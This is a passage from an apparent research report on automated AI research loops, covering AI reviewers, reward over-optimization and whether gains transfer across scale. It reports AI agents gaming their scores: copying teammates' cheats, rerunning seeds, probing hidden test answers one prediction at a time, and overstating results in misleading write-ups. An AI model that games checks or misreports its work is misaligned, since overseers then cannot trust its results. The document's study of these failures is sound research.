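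The longer the loop runs, the larger the share of cheats a check has to catch. To let through no more than one cheat on average, it would have to catch 82% of them over 700 experiments and 98% over 7,000. These percentages are based on the assumption that cheats occur independently, and may be too high if repairing one flaw in the scoring code prevents many later cheats.

Checking is more manageable because only accepted changes need it. In the example with 700 experiments, that is about 26 changes. But the person or program checking them needs the complete log and the code. InnovationEval would have missed Sol's reruns if it had relied on Sol's write-up.

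When many agents share a log, catching a cheat may not be enough to stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the shared log was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

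Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record.

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rates measured on agents working alone may therefore underestimate how often agents cheat in a team. An automated research loop could delete rejected cheats from its shared log instead of labeling them, so that later agents don't see them. It could keep a separate copy for the people who repair the scoring code.

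## What happens when the score is a reviewer's judgement?

When an agent speeds up a kernel, a timer can score the result. No simple measurement can show whether a paper is new, sound or important, so a system that writes papers relies on a judge, usually another language model. AI reviewers agree only loosely with human reviewers, and they give a better-written paper a higher score even when the content is the same. They have recently become very good at finding errors, but there is less evidence that they can recognize a worthwhile idea.

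Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator is strongest.

Human review is not a firm standard either. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

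### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that proposes an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Its reviewer, based on GPT-4o, made the same decision as the conference on 70% of 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, in which a model writes five reviews of each paper, then acts as senior reviewer and uses them to decide whether to accept the paper. Sakana AI says that this reviewer "matches human performance". The comparison uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

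| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (NeurIPS 2021) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the conference made its decisions after the model's training data ended. The automated reviewer matches the human score on them, but it makes the opposite mistake of accepting too many papers.

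That matters for a loop that keeps whatever its reviewer accepts. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which ten deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of the deserving papers and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the accepted papers would be deserving. A reviewer with the human error rates would accept about five deserving papers and 15 undeserving ones, which raises the deserving share to about 24%.

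*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent audit of the original system, found the opposite bias. The system's reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers and accepted only one, which human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the contrast suggests that an AI reviewer's bar for acceptance can vary greatly between versions or tests.

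Ranking papers may be easier than deciding which ones are good enough. *AI-Researcher* (2025) tested six AI evaluators on 32 pairs of similar papers, one accepted and one rejected. The evaluators picked the accepted paper in 66% to 91% of pairs. A loop can use such rankings to choose among its own papers, but it needs another way to decide when to stop.

Yamada and colleagues also used their reviewer to measure progress, and found that papers scored higher when the system used newer models or more compute. The evidence from human reviewers is thinner. The team selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that one received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The other two fell short, and the team itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main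 conference.

### Better scores from better prose

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an author could raise an AI reviewer's score without doing more research. In a single prompt, they gave a language model a paper's text and its first AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average. The researchers call this practice "paper laundering". It fits the definition of reward hacking, although an author who does it may only be trying to write more clearly.

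They also compared AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.1 and Claude, with the human reviewers of ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Adding more AI reviewers would help little. If every AI reviewer had these correlations, averaging any number of them would raise the correlation with the human score to at most 0.15/√0.49, or about 0.21. Noise in the human scores explains part of the disagreement.

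A larger comparison used 8,015 papers that had received both human and AI reviews. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time.

### The over-optimization curves

A judge's errors do more damage the harder a loop optimizes for the judge's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic measurement of this effect. It studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large reward model replaced the human raters. Its score was the target, and smaller reward models trained on comparisons it had labelled were the proxies.

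The experiments optimized against a proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Both methods shift the model toward answers it would originally have given less often. The *KL divergence* measures the size of that shift and is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The amount of optimization, d, is its square root:

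d = √(KL divergence from the starting model)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that these curves fitted the real gain, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate at which the real gain rises, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the judge. The curves are fitted to data rather than derived from theory, but the best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

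The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the real gain peaks at α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the top-scoring answer out of 60,000 is worse than the top-scoring answer out of ten, although its proxy score is higher. A judge with half the β would double the peak gain, but reaching that peak would take about 24 million answers.

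The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), if the logarithm is natural. Reinforcement learning needs a larger d than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

The decline also shows that more than ordinary noise was involved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove that in regressional Goodhart, where the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, the expected real gain always rises with the proxy score if the target and the noise are both normally distributed. A fall requires a different kind of noise or another form of Goodhart's law.

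### What has changed since 2025

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that researchers later found the same problem in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimization depends on the judge's training data. If M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the allowed KL divergence, or d², the achievable gain grows roughly as

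√(min(log M, K))

While K is small, the gain grows in proportion to d. Once K passes about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the judge provides no more useful information, and further optimization risks making the answers worse. Doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, but raises the gain by only about 41%. This is discouraging for research, where every comparison needs an expert. In experiments that used a large model in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

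It is also becoming possible to predict the real gain before optimizing. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses a sample of items that several people have rated to estimate A and B in the formula Ad + Bd², which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. This formula predicted gains on new items better than one without the Bd² term. But when they trained a model, it achieved only about half of the ideal gain at the same d. Their main tests also stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers and 5.6 for keeping the best of 700 papers.

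These experiments used texts such as chat answers, summaries and translations, so they don't give α and β for a reviewer of research papers. The closest evidence comes from *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Its system revised the code, experiments and text of 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of them rejected, over five rounds. Human reviews guided the first round and an AI reviewer guided the rest. That AI reviewer scored the best version of each paper 1.16 points higher than the original. A separate AI reviewer from Stanford, which the system never used, measured a gain of 0.65.

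Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved. The Stanford scores support this, and they were still higher for later versions, with no sign of a peak. But five rounds is little optimization, and picking the best of several versions inflates the gain. Part of the 0.65 gain may also come from better prose, since rewriting alone raised scores by 0.45 points with the AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested.

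The kind of criticism mattered more than the number of rounds. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. It resolved so few of these partly because it was instructed not to replace a paper's central contribution. In a separate sample of 500 rejected papers, weaknesses in the idea contributed to about half of the rejections.

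### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues used the people who knew each question best as judges, instead of AI. They took the central question from each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 and not yet public. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to answer each question. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

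The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no method of that kind could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

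The agents also had plenty of criticism to work with. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to read its paper, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear failure. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also consulted outside reviewing tools. In their final reports, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

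This record can't show how accurate the AI reviewer was. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A proper test would also need some strong papers.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Owen and Bye, however, found misleading write-ups in InnovationEval.

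Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written both, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

### Six ways a project goes wrong

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four earlier attempts to take a machine-learning idea all the way to a paper, using models from 2025. Three failed during the experiments or their evaluation. Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring problems:

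- *Training-data defaults.* The agent used outdated software libraries and commands even when its instructions said otherwise.
- *Implementation drift.* When a planned method proved difficult, the agent replaced it with a simpler one. In one project, training was 1% complete when it hit a time limit, and the agent switched to a standard technique that no longer tested the idea.
- *Lost context.* Over long projects, the agent forgot earlier settings and decisions. One draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.
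- *Overexcitement.* The agent reported success after obvious failures and described modest results as historic firsts.
- *Missing expertise.* One comparison went ahead although the baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the result meaningless.
- *Poor scientific taste.* The agent designed experiments that couldn't answer the question, or ran them with a single random seed.

Overexcitement is the most dangerous of these for an AI judge. Trehan and Chopra traced it partly to an evaluator that read the agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. A judge that sees only the finished paper has the same limitation, so it can't detect that the agent replaced the method halfway through unless the paper mentions it.

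A conference for AI-written research accepted the fourth project's paper. One human and two AI reviewers gave it borderline scores and criticized its narrow scope. A third AI reviewer recommended strong acceptance and found no significant weaknesses. Earlier in the project, meaningless output had gone unnoticed until a person stepped in.

Four attempts are too few to show how common each problem is, and some of the problems may already be less severe. The newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were, if anything, too quick to report a negative result. But agents in both studies showed poor judgement about which experiments were worth running.

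### Finding errors in policy papers

Of the tasks involved in reviewing, AI has improved most clearly at finding mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on economics papers that estimate the effects of government policies. They catalogued the errors such papers can contain and measured *recall*, the share of known errors that a checker finds. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold.

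The 99% figure is for papers with one planted error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as bad papers often do. The checkers' stated confidence is also too unreliable to show which papers a person still needs to read.

Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a checker that objected to everything would score 100%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain an error, and a checker flags 99 of them along with a fifth of the 900 sound papers. Only 35% of the 279 papers it flags contain an error. *Precision*, the share of a checker's objections that are correct, does account for false alarms, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured it on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The model with 99% recall may not be as precise.

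The catalogue is not presented as a complete list of possible errors. It also can't be used to decide whether a policy was worth studying, which is the kind of judgement the agents in the Kirgis study lacked.

### Keeping pace or sharing blind spots

Judges should improve along with the agents they judge, because the knowledge that helps a model design an experiment should also help it find flaws in one. In the 2022 experiments, the real gain peaked higher when the judge had more parameters or more training data. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make over-optimization worse. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same d, with almost the same gap between the proxy score and the real one. This result is encouraging, but neither model could study its judge and plan around it as a modern agent can.

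A loop can also improve a judge directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built agents that rewrite their own code, including the part that decides what to change next. On one task, the agents became better at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the improvement carried over to papers kept out of the search. But their score always came from past human decisions, and they could not change how it was calculated. The experiment shows that a loop can learn to imitate human reviewers more closely, but not that it could improve its judge on questions where no expert verdicts exist.

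A judge and a researcher built on similar models may make the same mistakes. Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, 200 contain an error the judge can recognize and another 20 contain one that both models regard as good practice. A judge with 30% recall on the recognizable errors misses 160 flawed papers. At 99% recall it misses 22, and 20 of those contain the shared error. Raising recall further would catch at most two more papers, and the judge would already score 99% on a benchmark of recognizable errors.

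The size of that shared portion in practice is unknown. The agreement between the GPT and Claude reviewers suggests that using a different company's model is not enough to remove it. A better safeguard is to give the judge evidence that the author did not write. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer built on a different family of models repeats the study using the saved records before the agent makes its revisions. That could expose a wrong number or a missing experiment even if both models would have found the text convincing. Whether the question was worth answering is still a matter of opinion, and the outside reviewers who rated Fujimura's five papers at or near workshop level were AI systems that read only the papers.

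## Do gains from small, cheap experiments carry over to large models?

Many gains from small experiments carry over to large models, but they often shrink, and some changes that help small models make large ones worse. Karpathy's agent found changes that also helped a model twice as deep, while a method that Anthropic's agents developed on small models made no measurable difference when researchers tried it on Claude. Small experiments can also lead an automated research loop to reject ideas that only help large models.

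Loops test on small models and short runs because large ones take too much compute. When model size and training data grow in proportion, the compute needed grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. A loop like Karpathy's, which discards about 97 of every 100 changes, could hardly test them all at full size.

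### When loss curves cross

As compute increases, a model's loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly toward a floor. A common formula for the loss is floor + a × C^(−b), where C is the compute, a sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and b sets how fast it falls. A training recipe with a low a does well in small runs, but if its b is also low, it will fall behind in large ones.

In this invented example, C is measured in multiples of the loop's usual run:

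- original recipe: loss = 2 + 1.6 × C^(−0.12)
- agent's version: loss = 2 + 1.5 × C^(−0.10)

| Compute | Original recipe | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.21 | 3.19 |
| 25 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.30 | 2.38 |

The loop accepts the agent's version. Reruns with new random seeds would support that decision, and so would a check with ten times the compute, where the only warning would be that the advantage had shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02. If the loop had started from the agent's version, it would have rejected a switch to the recipe that is better for large models.

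Real reversals can happen over a much smaller range. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat the training text when there isn't enough of it. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats (the usual unit of loss).

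Gains can also fade on larger models without reversing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. The best trained models only slightly faster than AdamW, the standard choice, and the speedup fell to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings also changed as training went on, so the best optimizer in a short run might not be the best in a longer one. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two optimizers that could beat AdamW on small models with large batches lost that advantage on larger models. Two others had a wide lead at 720 million parameters, so gains do not always fade.

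### Ideas that look modest when small

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much compute well-known improvements save at different scales. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. The tested changes to Transformers since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size, so ordinary refinements that an automated research loop finds in small experiments may also help large models.

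By contrast, the gain from switching to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, grew with scale. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss that small models can achieve, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch and a better rule for balancing model size against data together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

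That estimate is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark results, had too little data to test whether the rate of progress depends on scale. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a loop that selects ideas by testing them on small models will tend to miss the most valuable ones. Such misses don't lower p, the real share of the measured gains, because p includes only changes the loop accepted.

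In the same experiments, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only the 7.9-fold saving. This suggests that a forecast that multiplies separately measured gains would be too high even if every gain were real.

### Tuning and extrapolation

Some apparent failures of transfer come from poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained models of different sizes with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A comparison between two small models may therefore reflect only which one happened to get better settings.

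Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each small size to predict the loss of larger models accurately. With 4, they could see no regular relation between size and loss. By their figures, 256 runs at 34 million parameters use a quarter of the compute of a single run at one billion parameters. A loop that tries each change once, with settings tuned for the previous recipe, avoids using that compute but may reject a good change that only needed a different learning rate.

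Even careful tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe. Lourie and colleagues revisited whether a Transformer should normalize its internal values before or after each processing step, a question that took researchers nearly three years to settle. Their experiments used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Normalizing before each step was easier to tune and gave better results over the sizes they tested, which matches current practice.

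The curves predicted that normalizing first would stay ahead in much larger models if both designs had the same floor, but that normalizing afterward would eventually win if each had its own. Small runs can't show which assumption is right because they are still far above the floor, and repeated estimates of it varied widely. Lourie and colleagues advise relying on the curves only near the sizes tested.

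### Lower loss and better answers

A lower loss at full scale is still a proxy for what the model can do. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their architecture. This no longer holds when the data changes, and choosing data is one of the jobs that researchers now give to agents.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that lower loss did not always lead to better task performance. Even with the same data, performance on most tasks did not improve predictably with scale. It jumped suddenly on some and fell or showed no trend on others.

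Researchers who choose training data with small models often measure *decision accuracy*, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines as how often small models rank two datasets in the same order as large models do. A coin toss would score 50%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models often do no better than guessing on benchmarks, so their scores are a poor guide to which dataset is better for a large model.

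Measurements finer than accuracy help small experiments predict how large models will perform. If a small model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 20% to 24%, it has learned something, even though it may still get the question wrong. *DataDecide* (2025) found that, at small scales, such probabilities predicted the better dataset at least as well as benchmark accuracy did. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the losses of small models closely tracked those of large models even on two benchmarks where the small models were only guessing.

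The learning rate used in small runs also affects how well their results carry over. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 training runs, found that dataset rankings from small and large models agreed only modestly at standard learning rates, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs improved agreement on nearly every measure.

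### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. By May 2025, participants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. The contest also produced Muon, an optimizer that later helped train much larger models, so ideas from a small, narrow contest can carry over.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) tested whether agents could repeat that progress. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speedup of the next. Without hints, agents recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best agent recovered 46% when given detailed descriptions of the solution.

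The agents did worse when they had to build on their own work. The best one recovered about 60% of the first speedup, but when it started from its own code, it recovered about 20% of the second and none of the third. The models were from 2025, and newer ones are much better.

In *Aster* (2026), an AI system cut the NanoGPT speedrun record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level GPU code. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Its later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models, with a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of that gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%.

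All these results come from the small model. Only a trial on a large model could show whether an agent has found an improvement that carries over, as Muon did, or a setting that happens to suit the contest.

In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents used ten-minute training runs to pursue nine different goals, such as using less memory or fewer parameters, while keeping the loss below a limit. A new search then combined their discoveries into one recipe. When trained for an hour, this recipe reached a held-out loss 2% lower than the reference recipe's at essentially the same model size. The discoveries were therefore still useful in a run six times as long, but the experiment did not test a larger model.

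### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score was the *performance gap recovered*. A student no better than its teacher gets 0, and a student as good as one trained on correct answers gets 1. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion.

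Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 0.97 within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the test set as often as they liked, which made it a validation set and probably inflated the 0.97.

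Tests on other data are better evidence of what the agents had found. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming problems, changing their settings but not their design. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it depended on the strong model's unaided answers, which were much weaker there.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting, but here it raised the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the large model's own judgements too crudely, so a better adaptation might have worked. One attempt with one method isn't enough to tell, but it shows that a large gain on small models can disappear at production scale.

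The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.
- On programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were more reliable. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
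- They changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the hidden answer.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for the whole project. Testing on out-of-distribution questions didn't expose all of it either. The shortcuts in mathematics and programming still worked, because a common answer is often correct on those questions too. Testing on new data exposes a shortcut only if the data don't contain the pattern the shortcut relies on.

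### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, had better results with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small models to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one behavior at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

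The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve on any one of them. A method that closed half of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

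The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, up to 14 billion parameters. It also held in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior in conversation.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

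Cheating was less common than the weak-to-strong study's account would suggest. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly reruns of the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of those attempts became a reported method.

### Several scores at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested what happens when agents optimize for a single benchmark. One team used only Open Prompt Injection, which tests resistance to hidden instructions. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and the model got worse on a third. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each team optimized for a different benchmark and improved its score on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't used was close to zero.

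The prompt-injection method did close 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark held out in the main experiment. If Chen, Wen and Kirchner had checked only that benchmark, the method would have appeared to generalize. A single held-out benchmark is a weak safeguard if it resembles the one the agents were optimizing for.

Using several scores doesn't remove the problem entirely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited methods from different points in the ranking for two failures. On Petri's ten-point scale for prompt injection, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the winner was no better than the middle method. Audit results therefore improved little or not at all between the middle of the ranking and the top. This could be overfitting, or the small models may have been close to the best behavior they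 can manage. Eight audited methods are too few to tell.

Agents can also trade one ability for another when they see all the scores. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data for mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science. The best agent raised the average on hidden tests by 2.3 points. On one model, its choices raised the medicine score by 14.8 points but lowered the mathematics score by 4.3. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, the score the agent could see peaked before the last round, so continuing made the model worse even by that measure.

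*Athanor* (2026) reports a stronger result. Four agents turned a raw four-billion-parameter model into a general assistant in 104 hours, for about $12,000. Their model scored 67.3 on the tests they used during development, against 66.5 for the developer's own version. It also matched that version on held-out tests, scoring 48.2 against 47.9.

### Improving the agent instead of the model

Some loops keep the language model fixed and improve the program around it. The self-rewriting agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) raised their score on 50 programming tasks from 14% to 34%. Their score on the full benchmark, where most tasks were new, rose from 8% to 27%, so nearly all of the gain carried over.

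The agents practiced writing rewards that teach a simulated robot to walk. They were then tested on writing a reward that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible, and their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Their score for predicting whether new papers would be accepted rose from 0 to 71%, but this overstates the improvement because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Agents developed on these two tasks were also better at creating programs for a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

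The language model stayed the same throughout, so these results show transfer between tasks but not to stronger models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* tested transfer to stronger models. Its loop selected changes using Gemini 3 Flash, and the final agent also beat the original when both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. The gains were smaller on MLE-bench, where the improvement with Fable 5 was within one standard error. A stronger model may benefit less from the program around it.

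### The cost of confirmation

Gains from small experiments are more likely to carry over to large models if researchers optimize for several scores and test on different data. They can do both with a small model, but neither will show whether two loss curves cross at a larger size. Checking for a crossing requires a larger confirmation run, which costs more the larger the model researchers ultimately want to train.

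Suppose that model has 100 billion parameters. A trial at a tenth of its size takes 1% of the compute of the full training run, so testing 20 changes separately takes 20%. If the next model has a trillion parameters, a trial at a tenth of its size takes 100 times as much compute as before. Researchers could keep using the old trial size, but then each result would have to hold over a 100-fold increase in size and a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

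Testing all 20 changes together takes only one run but, as with Karpathy's 20 changes, doesn't show which ones helped. Large runs also take longer, and until one finishes, an automated research loop either waits or builds further changes on gains that may not be real.

Searching directly on larger models avoids some of this uncertainty but takes much more compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner searched on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they gave each of 12 agents eight GPUs for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours in total, while each search on the small models used at most 240 hours of training. However, according to Lourie and colleagues' results, larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so a confirmation run needs less tuning than the small experiments that led to it.

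## Do benchmark gains reflect wider ability?

Benchmark gains only partly reflect wider ability. Over the past year, AI agents have improved quickly at real freelance projects, including many that involve little programming. But the best-known coding benchmarks can no longer rank the leading agents, and many of their tasks are faulty. A confirmation run on a large model doesn't solve this problem, because it can only show that the model is better at what its tests measure.

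### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that gains made inside a laboratory will not spread to most other skills. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. His argument, from May 2026, runs as follows:

1. *Skills need practice.* Models get good at what they have a chance to practice, which is why their abilities are so uneven. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer may spend a week correcting a single failure.
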